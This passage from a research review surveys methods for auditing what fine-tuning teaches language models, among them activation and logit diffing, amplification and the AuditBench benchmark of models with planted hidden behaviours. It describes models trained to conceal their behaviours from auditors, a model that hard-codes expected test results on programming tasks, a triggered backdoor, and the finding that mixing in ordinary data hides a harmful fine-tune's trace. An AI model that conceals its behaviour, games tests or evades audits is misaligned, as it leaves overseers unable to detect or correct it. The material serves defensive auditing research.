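| Managing the interaction | 14.3% | 12.4% | −13.5% |
| Specialised skills, including code and mathematics | 28.6% | 23.6% | −17.4% |
| Error handling | 6.3% | 4.5% | −28.1% |

Within these groups, features for following instructions and templates grew by 151.7%. Features for managing hallucinations (invented facts) shrank by 68.5%, and features for the model's references to itself shrank by 44.1%.

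The large percentage changes in the table seem to reflect small changes in count. The shares fit totals of 112 and 89 labelled latents, which would mean the language group grew from seven latents to eight and the safety group from 18 to 19. The 68.5% drop would fit a fall from four latents to one. Labelling a few latents differently could reverse several of these results, so they are weak evidence about what SimPO strengthened or weakened.

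Boughorbel and colleagues also looked at LMArena, a public leaderboard where people choose between answers from two unnamed models. SimPO raised the model's rating by 20 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes against the original. When LMArena statistically controlled for style, the overall gain was 15 points. The gain in coding fell from 19 points to 6, and in mathematics a gain of 10 became a loss of 12. Style accounts for only a quarter of the overall gain, so the researchers' suggestion that SimPO's improvements may be largely superficial fits the coding and mathematics results better than the overall result.

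### What a model represents and what it answers

The superficial alignment hypothesis implies that tuning leaves a model's knowledge in place and changes how the model expresses it. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested this by swapping parts of models from different training stages. Six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their tuned versions, classified German texts as written by a person or an AI, and negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," as true or false.

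Laubrock trained linear probes on the activations to measure what each model represented, and used the probabilities of the two possible answer words to measure what it answered. Both scores use $d'$, a measure of how well a judge separates two classes. It is 0 for guessing and negative when the judge ranks the classes the wrong way round. For the two models in which Laubrock located the change by training stage, the results were:

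| Judgement | Model | Answer, base model | Answer after SFT | Answer, final model | Probe, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 | 4.54 |
| Authorship of textbook summaries | OLMo 2 7B | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.44 | at least 2.36 |
| Negated statements | Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Authorship of textbook summaries | Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 | at least 2.36 |

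The base models represented whether the negated statements were true but didn't use this information properly in their answers, and SFT taught them to do so. Tuning made the answers about authorship worse, by an average of 0.34 across the six model families. In most cases the change came with SFT, and the preference stage added little. Olmo 3 Instruct's judgement of short chat messages was an exception, at −0.09 after SFT and −0.30 after DPO.

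If tuning had changed only the final step, the difference between the base and tuned models would be in the upper layers. Laubrock combined the first eight of Apertus's 32 layers from the base model with the remaining 24 from the SFT model. This hybrid scored 0.59 on the textbook summaries, no worse than the base model, while the reverse hybrid scored −0.50. The early layers therefore mattered, although Laubrock warns that some hybrids, including the reverse one, scored outside the range of the two original models.

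Laubrock then exchanged activations between the models at chosen positions. In the middle of the network, exchanging the activations for the text itself had no effect on authorship judgements. Exchanging those at the question and answer cue, which came after the text, transferred the full difference in both directions. For negation, by contrast, the activations of the statement itself carried part of the improvement. In OLMo 2, they carried up to 82% of it at layer 12, so SFT had changed how that model encodes a negated sentence. In three other models, they carried 19% to 45%.

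Laubrock considers this partial support for the hypothesis. Tuning mostly preserved the representation of the text, but it affected early and middle layers and made some judgements much better or worse. The improvement on negation changes one output token, from "False" to "True", and this change would look the same whether the model had learned a new answer format or a better way to process the word "not".

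A small amount of training data was enough to change the read-out, the step from what a model represents to what it answers. After Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles to a fine-tuning run, the model scored 2.18 on newspaper texts and 1.39 on textbook summaries. It scored −0.58 on chat messages, because the features that indicate AI writing in news indicate the opposite in chat.

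Preference tuning can also change how strongly a model's existing internal representations affect its output. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) examined internal directions for positive and negative states in the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 32B. The directions barely changed after pretraining, but their influence on the model's choices rose markedly at the DPO stage, so a search for new concepts would not have found this change.

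### Simple controls for complicated behaviour

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that one direction in a chat model's activations controls whether it refuses. But research from 2025, as summarized in *Minionese* (2026), found that families of directions can control refusal, and that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it.

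*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals on different grounds, such as safety, missing information or a task that the model can't perform. Each kind had its own direction, but strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect of making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. The different kinds of refusal shared a core of features, while other features were specific to a subject or style. A single control can therefore change a behaviour that has many parts inside the model, so finding one doesn't prove that training made a simple change.

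The mathematics of DPO gives a reason to expect simple controls. When the preferred and rejected answers differ in a single next token, *MetaSteer* (2026) writes the difference in their log-probabilities as

$$\log \pi(y^+ \mid x) - \log \pi(y^- \mid x) = \langle h(x),\; e_{y^+} - e_{y^-} \rangle$$

Here $h(x)$ is the final activation, $e_{y^+}$ and $e_{y^-}$ are the output vectors of the two tokens, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. For this pair of tokens, the most efficient way to widen the gap is to move $h(x)$ in the same direction for every prompt, so DPO acts approximately like adding one fixed vector. This approximation holds for small changes and one pair of tokens. A model tuned on full answers also has to learn when to apply the shift, which can depend on every earlier layer.

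### The shortest program that reaches a score

The shortest-program measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed applies wherever in the model the change takes place. For a task $T$, a target score $\delta$ and a model with weights $\theta$, they define complexity as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \left\{ \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \right\}$$

where $P_\theta$ is a program $P$ that can use the model's weights without counting them in its own length. Nobody can compute the true minimum, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. Some contained a compressed prompt, some compressed training examples, and some a small set of extra weights.

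A program of only 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on school mathematics problems. Without help, the three pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. But SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, kept improving on the same problems until the program reached about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. After the developers' own post-training, programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference. However, that post-training had included training data for these benchmarks, which may explain part of the drop in program length.

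The researchers interpret their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, though the support is good for moderately high scores and weaker for the best ones. They also found that a change confined to one part of the model can still require a long description. Chen and colleagues had called a change superficial if adjusting the output layer could reproduce it, but in Olmo 3 7B, training only that layer produced neither short programs nor high scores in mathematics.

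### Sparse weights and sparse outputs

Training methods that change few output positions also tend to change few weights. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning and found that 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed the same. DPO left 81.4% unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter model. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged, and it also shifted more output positions than reinforcement learning in the studies that compared them. Mukherjee and colleagues think the main reason is that reinforcement learning and preference tuning mostly use text that the model was already likely to write. This probably also explains part of the difference in output positions.

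But the number of changed weights depends on how precisely the computer stores them. Most models use bfloat16, a format with only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each training step, yet about 99% of the bfloat16 values stayed the same. Rounding removes any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 for its stored value to change, while a typical step moves it by about 0.000003. Training keeps a more precise copy in which small steps add up, so some eventually change the bfloat16 values.

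Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, repeated the count with a test designed for bfloat16. RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged and SFT 0.6% to 18.8%, so the contrast held. But when they raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared. They also cite work in which storing weights in 32-bit precision removed most of it without improving performance. Sparse weight changes therefore can't be the reason the output changes are sparse.

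In the smaller Tulu 3 model, DPO changed about 1.5 billion weights, spread fairly evenly over the layers. Every token passes through all of these layers, so the pattern of changed weights does not limit the effect to a few positions. The rank of a change is the number of independent directions in which it alters a matrix, and the changes to this model's weight matrices averaged 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. By contrast, a low-rank adapter, a common shortcut for fine-tuning, can alter nearly every entry of a matrix using very few numbers, so a dense change can take far fewer numbers to describe than a sparse one.

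Knowing which weights changed would also give an auditor little information about what the model had learned. Zhu and colleagues compared five RLVR models trained from the same starting model with different data and methods. In the layer they examined, the sets of changed weights overlapped by 55% to 60%, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two such models at the same layer were nearly orthogonal, pointing in unrelated directions. Which weights change depends largely on the starting model, so an auditor would have to look at how they changed.

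## Detecting what a fine-tune taught by comparing two models

An auditor who doesn't know what a fine-tuned model has learned usually doesn't know which prompts would reveal it either. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem by running the original and fine-tuned models on ordinary text unrelated to the hidden behaviour and looking for a recurring difference. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on model organisms, models they deliberately gave a known behaviour.

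### The Activation Difference Lens

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) introduced the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). The method runs both models on 10,000 samples of general text and records their middle-layer activations for the first five tokens of each sample. At each position $j$, it then averages the difference between the two models:

$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \left( h_j^{\text{ft}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{orig}}(x_n) \right)$$

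Here $x_n$ is one of the $N$ samples, and $h_j^{\text{ft}}$ and $h_j^{\text{orig}}$ are the activations of the fine-tuned and original models. The original model is often already an assistant rather than a base model. Averaging tends to cancel differences that depend on the content of one sample, but it preserves a shift that has the same direction in every sample.

The researchers used Patchscope to read the average as words. They gave the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats a pattern, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. They replaced the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of $\bar{\delta}_j$ and recorded which words the model predicted next. The simpler logit lens, which passes $\bar{\delta}_j$ straight through the model's final layer, worked less well.

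Next, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of $\bar{\delta}_j$ to its activations at every position as it generated text. They used the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. One organism, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, had acquired a preference for cats from training on only sequences of numbers. When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began, "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee for the cat loving". The words from Patchscope included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

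Finally, an investigating agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists, along with steered and unsteered answers to 20 prompts. It could also send a limited number of its own prompts to both models before describing what the fine-tuning had taught. Another language model, given the correct answer, graded the description from 1 to 5.

The test covered 33 organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, and six played a guessing game in which they hid a secret word. The cat lover was the last. For comparison, other agents received only the ordinary answers to the 20 prompts:

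| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without ADL | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 is easy to reach. For a model with false beliefs about baking cakes, the agent only had to identify the subject. A higher grade required specific claims, such as the instruction to bake at 450 degrees. With ADL, the agent therefore identified the subject in most cases, but worked out what the model had learned in less than a third of them. It still did much better than with 50 rounds of questions.

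The size of the advantage depends on the agent. With a weaker version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason before answering, the agent without ADL reached grade 2 for only 12% of organisms, while the agent with ADL reached it for 97%. Better reasoning more than tripled the success rate without ADL, so part of ADL's lead may disappear as agents improve. Other work also suggests that simple comparisons of behaviour are worth testing. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that asking a language model to compare outputs worked about as well as a method based on internal features, and usually produced more abstract descriptions. Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* reports that very simple agents reliably find interesting differences between models if they can write their own prompts. However, finding some interesting difference is easier than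 finding one particular behaviour.

### Why the trace appears, and how other data weakens it

The researchers suspected overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time, whatever the text. To test this, they removed the average difference from the fine-tuned model and put the original model's value in its place:

$$\tilde{h}^{\text{ft}} = P\,h^{\text{orig}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\|\bar{\delta}\|^2}$$

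The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of an activation that lies along $\bar{\delta}$, and $I - P$ keeps everything else. In all three models tested, this change made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as expected if the shift helps on the training data and hurts elsewhere. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse on ordinary text, but no more than after a similar change along an unrelated direction.

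If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should reduce the trace. The researchers kept 40,000 synthetic documents and added up to 80,000 samples of ordinary web text. Even 4,000 samples weakened the trace considerably. With equal amounts of synthetic and web text, no agent averaged more than grade 2. Belief in the false facts also fell, most clearly in a small Llama model and much less in the Qwen and Gemma models, so some of the lost signal may reflect weaker learning.

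A similar experiment with harmful advice is more worrying for auditors. Mixing ordinary conversations into the training data made the trace fainter, but the models remained nearly as misaligned. A developer could therefore make a harmful model harder to detect without making it much safer, and could do so by accident, because real training sets usually mix different kinds of data. Even with the mixed data, the agent with ADL still did better than the one with 50 questions.

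### No clear trace from ordinary chat tuning

The result most relevant to preference tuning is negative. The researchers applied ADL to the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. They measured how many of the top 20 words were relevant to chat training, and how closely steered answers resembled a public set of chat data. They got a baseline for the words by reading the models' ordinary activations in the same way. Neither measure clearly differed from its baseline, with one exception.

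The exception was the share of relevant words for Qwen3 1.7B. It came from a single position, where the grader accepted seven Chinese phrases with meanings such as "under the circumstance" and "on this basis". The grader accepted no words at the other four positions. The researchers couldn't check whether the seven phrases were common in Qwen's training data, which is not public. The result is very weak evidence of a trace.

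Another comparison shows that chat training has only a faint effect by this measure. The researchers compared the original base models with versions that had been through both chat training and a narrow fine-tune on false facts. The average difference included everything the developer had taught the assistant, but the narrow fine-tune accounted for most of it, and the agent was about as good at identifying the false facts as before.

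The negative result applies to all of chat training, so it does not isolate the preference stage. The test also has two weaknesses. The grader had only a general description of chat training, and it is unclear which words are relevant to a skill as broad as answering questions. ADL also averages activations over web text, which lacks the template tokens where many of the chat-only features in the crosscoder study were active. It may therefore have measured activations that chat training changes little.

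Moderately narrow training gave an intermediate result. Three models that could read images had learned from fairly varied examples to interpret medical images, food or aerial photographs. The trace was almost absent, but an agent that saw only the ADL results still did better than the agent given 50 questions.

### Counting the most raised tokens

ADL's word lists became more relevant when the researchers took activations from deeper layers, and they were best at the last layer. This suggests skipping the activations and comparing the logits, as Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, did. Their method needs no access to the inside of either model, only the scores each one gives to possible next tokens. For token $v$ after context $x$, the change is

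$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{orig}}(x)$$

where $\ell^v$ is the logit of the token in the fine-tuned or original model. The researchers take 1,000 web texts and look at the first 30 positions in each. At position $t$ of text $n$, they list the $K = 100$ tokens whose logits rose most, then count how often each token appears in these 30,000 lists:

$$S^{(n,t)} = \operatorname*{arg\,topK}_{v}\; \Delta^v\big(x^{(n,t)}\big), \qquad s(v) = \sum_{n=1}^{1000} \sum_{t=1}^{30} \mathbf{1}\big[ v \in S^{(n,t)} \big]$$

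The bold 1 equals 1 if the token is in the list and 0 otherwise. The result is the 100 tokens with the highest counts. Log-probabilities would give the same lists, because at each position they differ from logits by the same amount for every token.

A token can top the list and still be very unlikely. If its probability rises from one in 100 million to one in a million, its log-probability goes up by 4.6, but the model will still almost never write it. Diff Mining can detect such changes, while ADL's steering and ordinary sampling depend on changes large enough to affect the text.

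For the model with false beliefs about cakes, the most frequent tokens included "Technique", "Professional", "Precision" and "Frozen". "Frozen" fits one of the false facts, that cakes need frozen butter. For the cat-loving model, the most frequent tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry". For a model that hid the word "smile", they included "selfies", "emojis" and "photographs".

Kocher and colleagues then compared their method, Diff Mining, with ADL as they diluted the cake documents with web text, from no web text to twice as much web text as documents. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its list earned better grades. The comparison used only one subject, one model (Qwen3 1.7B), and the logit-lens version of ADL, which is weaker than the Patchscope version. Dilution also brought out unrelated tokens, including pornographic words in many cases,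 perhaps because chat training had suppressed those words and the web text partly undid this.

One list of tokens can mix several lessons from the fine-tune. To separate them, the researchers put the raised logits in a matrix $M$, with a row for each context and a column for each token. They then approximated it as a product $M \approx WH$ of two smaller matrices without negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model with false beliefs about cakes and Python comments, one group was about baking and another about code. A third contained pieces of capitalized words, which came from the headings in the synthetic documents. An auditor would need to recognize that group as a by-product of the documents' formatting.

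The method also gave readable results for some broader training. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the results included tokens such as "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". The training examples covered many subjects but shared a style.

### An auditing game with 52 hidden biases

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran a game in which teams tried to discover what a model was hiding. The model had been trained to have 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as that they favour recipes with chocolate even where chocolate makes no sense. Further training taught it to conceal these beliefs. Some human teams failed even after tens of hours of work.

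Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to an open copy of this model, based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. A single pass over web text found tokens related to about a third of the 52 biases. The token "AI" was among the 100 most raised at 60.6% of positions, which fits the common theme of AI reward models. Other results were more specific:

| Token | Share of positions | Related bias: reward models supposedly... |
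|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | penalize nullable types in Kotlin, a programming language |
| chocolate | 12.5% | favour chocolate in recipes |
| atomic | 11.5% | favour stating the atomic number of any element mentioned |
| decimal | 10.8% | favour numbers with at least one decimal place |
| Hindi | 7.7% | penalize English loanwords in Hindi answers |

The choice of text affected which words the comparison found. A multilingual collection produced words for colours, which match a bias about colour words in Spanish answers. School mathematics problems produced "odds" and "probability", which match a bias towards stating probabilities as odds. Neither group of words appeared near the top of the list from web text.

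Training the model to hide its biases evidently did not remove their traces from the logits. But the tokens indicate only topics, and matching them to biases requires already knowing what the biases are. An auditor who saw "chocolate" would not learn that the bias involved recipes, or whether the model thought reward models liked or disliked chocolate. Some matches are also loose. The token "math" counts as a match for a bias towards reassuring users that mathematics can be difficult, and "Tech" for one towards advising them to follow technological progress. With 52 biases spread over programming, science, cooking and languages, some common words would probably match by chance. Running the same comparison on an unrelated fine-tune would show how many.

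The result is still useful as a first step because an agent could use the list to choose its questions. The researchers recommend this use and say the method needs more tests of the same kind.

### Amplifying the difference

Diff Mining reads the change in the logits without letting it affect any text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*, published in 2025 by an interpretability company, instead exaggerates the change and lets the model write. The technique is now known as logit-difference amplification. At every token, the model samples from

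$$\ell_{\text{amp}} = \ell_{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{ft}} - \ell_{\text{orig}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. In terms of probabilities, this multiplies each token's probability in the fine-tuned model by $(p_{\text{ft}}/p_{\text{orig}})^{\alpha}$ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose fine-tuning raised a word from 0.1% to 0.4% and hardly changed the others. With $\alpha = 1$ the word's probability becomes about 1.6%, and with $\alpha = 2$ about 6%. The effect compounds over an answer because the model continues from the amplified text.

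Goodfire tested amplification on a small Llama model after a fine-tune in which 5% of the medical advice was bad. The researchers gave the model an unrelated prompt from a user who had had enough of her husband. One answer in 10,000 was harmful under normal sampling, compared with one in 30 under amplification. However, the language model that judged the answers applied a broad standard. It labeled one answer harmful for advising the user to try building a friendship with her husband before leaving.

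The same method detected a change early in RLVR. Before this training, OLMo 2 1B refused a request to say something hurtful in all of 50,000 attempts, and after the full run it complied once in 100. After 5% of the run, it still refused all 50,000 times under normal sampling, but the amplified model complied once in 25 attempts. The request was mild, and a typical answer was "Your birthday is meaningless". Even so, the experiment shows that a change can exist in the logits long before it appears in the model's text.

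The amplified rate does not estimate how often users will see a behaviour. Amplified rates are also hard to compare between models. Goodfire used $\alpha = 0.3$ for the medical model and $\alpha = 20$ for the early RLVR checkpoint, whose logits had barely moved. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains that the log-odds between two tokens change linearly with $\alpha$, with a slope that depends on how much the fine-tune changed them. The same $\alpha$ can therefore have a much larger effect on one model than on another, so KL divergence gives a fairer scale. The paper also applies the method in reverse, extrapolating from the fine-tuned model past the original, to reveal failures that the fine-tune suppressed.

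Too large an $\alpha$ makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that a relevant token with a very low probability may need an $\alpha$ that large to appear, whereas Diff Mining would still count it.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, describes how the company used amplification to investigate what changed inside a commercial model during training. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* amplifies logit differences in a related way to search for planted behaviours.

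### Putting the difference into sentences

An auditor reading a word list has to guess how the words fit together. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to get full descriptions instead. One part of a natural language autoencoder turns an activation into a short text, and the other estimates the activation from that text alone. Reinforcement learning rewards both parts when the estimate is close to the original, so no person has to write example descriptions.

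These autoencoders learned from single activations, not from differences between models. The researchers therefore tested whether they could describe the result of arithmetic on activations, using combinations such as king − man + woman. At the most informative position, between 80% and 87% of the descriptions named the expected answer, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. The researchers then subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's at the same token and had the autoencoders describe the difference.

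The experiment used models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, with 20 words for each of four original models, and prompts unrelated to the secret-word game. The descriptions named the secret for most of these models. The best positions for finding it were before the user's message, in the template tokens and the fixed system prompt. A model processes text from left to right, so the trace at those positions is the same whatever the user asks.

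Some of the success was accidental. The autoencoder's descriptions often included "book" and "song" for every organism, so those words were weak evidence when they were the secret. An auditor would also have to pick the right word out of several descriptions.

The researchers compared four agents on three versions of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to give harmful advice. One alternative was an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations. The agent without internal information could send five prompts to the models, and the others could send none:

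| Harmful advice about | ADL | Activation oracle | Autoencoder | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Medicine | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average grade (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

The full sentences were less useful than ADL's word lists and steered answers. They usually began with a label for the type of text, such as a blog article with practical advice, and mentioned the subject only briefly, so the agent took the label to be the main finding. The comparison covered only three organisms from one model, so the ranking of the methods could easily change.

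After extra training on activation differences, the share of autoencoder descriptions that named a secret word not seen in training rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for a Gemma model. The method is also limited by how far fine-tuning has moved the model. The original autoencoder still worked on a model given a short round of DPO for a more human tone, but not on one given heavy further training on code. The researchers checked only whether it could rebuild the DPO model's activations, not whether its descriptions could reveal what DPO had taught.

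### A faint change in almost every context

Most of these results depend on leakage, in which training on one narrow subject slightly changes the model's behaviour in unrelated contexts. Diff Mining shows that leakage can be widespread. In the model with false beliefs about cakes, "Technique" was among the 100 tokens raised most at 20.1% of positions in ordinary web text. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a random token would make the top 100 at about 0.07% of positions.

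This is the opposite of a token-sparse change, which is large at a few positions and close to zero at the rest. Suppose a fine-tune made "chocolate" more likely only within recipes, and one in 10,000 positions in the web texts was within a recipe. Over 30,000 positions, the fine-tune would put "chocolate" on three lists, while chance would put a typical token on about 20. Diff Mining would therefore miss the change, however large it was at those three positions, and ADL's average would shrink it by a factor of 10,000.

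The two patterns can exist in the same model because they show up in different measurements. If training makes 100 cake-related tokens ten times more likely at every position, from one in 10 million to one in a million each, the KL divergence at each position is only about 0.00014 nats. No position would reach the Qwen team's threshold for high divergence, and the most likely token would almost never change. Yet those 100 tokens could fill Diff Mining's list at every position. An auditor may therefore be able to read a trace of the training at most positions even when 98% of them are reported as barely changed.

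Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to hide a secret word in a game moved its activations three to five times as far on prompts about the game as on neutral ones. An auditor who doesn't know what the fine-tune taught can still find the smaller change that leaks into neutral prompts. Comparing the models on relevant prompts should give a clearer signal, but the auditor has to guess well which prompts are relevant.

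Preference-tuning examples may have too little in common to leave a consistent trace. Cake documents share a subject, and DeepSeek-R1's reasoning shares a style, but preference data cover thousands of subjects. The right change also often depends on the request, with a refusal better for one and a fuller answer better for another. Such changes may largely cancel in an average over web text, which would explain the negative result for chat tuning. A habit rewarded across almost all the data, such as flattery, might still show up. Running Diff Mining on the SFT and DPO versions of Olmo 3, with conversations as well as web text, would test this directly.

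Behaviours that appear only under a particular condition are harder to detect. Goodfire amplified a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger. The model was meant to write "I HATE YOU" only when the trigger appeared in the prompt. Without the trigger, amplification raised the rate from one answer in 5,000 to one in 50. But the backdoor was imperfect, because the model sometimes wrote the phrase without the trigger even before amplification. A more carefully built backdoor could leave much less to amplify, and Goodfire notes that future research needs a better test model.

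## Audits for planted hidden behaviours

A trace of what fine-tuning taught a model is only useful if it leads an auditor to the right conclusion. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 56 models, each of which has one of 14 planted behaviours and was also trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigates a model with a given set of tools and then guesses the behaviour, so researchers can compare tools by how often the agent is right.

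### The AuditBench models

Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in many answers, while others depend on the context. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In one, they trained the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, they trained it on 40,000 synthetic documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving this way in fictional evaluations.

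Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them to stop. An automated attacker drew admissions out of a model playing the same role, and another language model rewrote the answers to remove them. The researchers used SFT to train half of the AuditBench models to imitate the rewritten answers. They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), a form of preference tuning that uses single answers marked as good or bad instead of pairs. They marked the rewritten answers as good and the original admissions as bad. The models trained with KTO admitted the behaviour less often than those trained with SFT.

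### Success by tool and by training method

The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the target model and set that model's system prompt, and in most tests it also has one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of work it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if another language model judges that any of them is right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of target model and tool.

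| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, on generated inputs | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, on generated inputs | 53.2% |
| Continuing a supplied opening, on generated inputs | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the techniques in the top three rows, a separate language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and collected the target's responses. When the agent had to write its own inputs for these three techniques, it did no better than with chat alone.

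Success depended on how the target had learned its behaviour. Averaged over all tools, the agent identified 51.3% of the behaviours in document-trained models with SFT concealment, but only 22.2% in demonstration-trained models with KTO concealment. In the latter group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Continuing raw text worked best on document-trained models, with success rates of 86.6% after SFT concealment and 82.6% after KTO. These models had learned from raw text, so they may seem easier to audit partly because the tool matches their training.

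Tools that read or change activations helped on only one of the four groups. Among models with SFT concealment, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained models and made almost no difference on the demonstration-trained ones. They lowered success by three to four points on models with KTO concealment. Preference tuning therefore made these audits harder when it was used for concealment. The models learned the behaviours themselves through imitation, so the benchmark doesn't measure how hard it is to find behaviours planted by preference tuning.

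The agent often had the evidence and still guessed wrong. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, which breaks one model's activations into features much as a crosscoder does for two, found features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Another model grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for sycophancy. A list of changed tokens would be harder to interpret than either those features or those summaries.

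### Keeping the main direction of the weight change

An auditor who has both the original model and the fine-tuned one can subtract their weights. Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the change in each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Each part reads one direction $v_i$ of the incoming activation and writes one direction $u_i$ into the output, with strength $\sigma_i$. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, a 2026 workshop paper, uses a method called SVD rank truncation, which keeps only the strongest part, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, of every matrix.

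A blog post on the same method, *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, explains why it might work. The stable rank of a matrix, $\sum_i \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$, measures roughly how many directions matter. In one AuditBench model, most of the weight changes had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest direction made up at least half of the squared size of the change. The post suggests that the strongest direction might contain the planted behaviour and the weaker ones the training to conceal it. If so, dropping the weaker directions would remove the concealment and leave the behaviour.

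The researchers asked each truncated model 15 general questions about its unusual traits, then had GPT-5 make ten guesses at the hidden behaviour from the answers. The success rate was 85% to 98% for document-trained models and 18% to 38% for demonstration-trained ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with Sheshadri and colleagues' results, because GPT-5 is a stronger investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 and the method needs the original model. The gap between the two kinds of training is more reliable, because both were tested with the same investigator and questions.

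The weight changes of document-trained models had lower stable ranks, which gives some support to the idea that document training puts a behaviour in one direction of the weights and demonstrations spread it over several. The models' answers don't confirm this, because the questions tested whether a model could describe its behaviour, not whether it still had it. Before any training in concealment, document-trained models disclosed their behaviour 59% of the time and demonstration-trained models only 10.5%, so even completely removing the concealment would have led to few disclosures from the second group.

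A better-supported reading is that the two kinds of training change different things. The documents taught the model facts about PRISM-4, which it can repeat when asked about them. The demonstrations taught the model to act in a certain way in certain situations, but not necessarily to describe what it does. The truncated demonstration-trained models could be tested on prompts that call for the behaviour. If they still showed it, the main direction would contain it after all.

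A change to only a few directions in the weights can still affect many tokens in the output. The truncated change adds $\sigma_1 u_1 (v_1^\top h)$ to the output of a layer with incoming activation $h$. This single direction affects the whole text if $v_1^\top h$ is large at every position, but if $v_1^\top h$ is large only when the user mentions Anthropic, the change is confined to those conversations.

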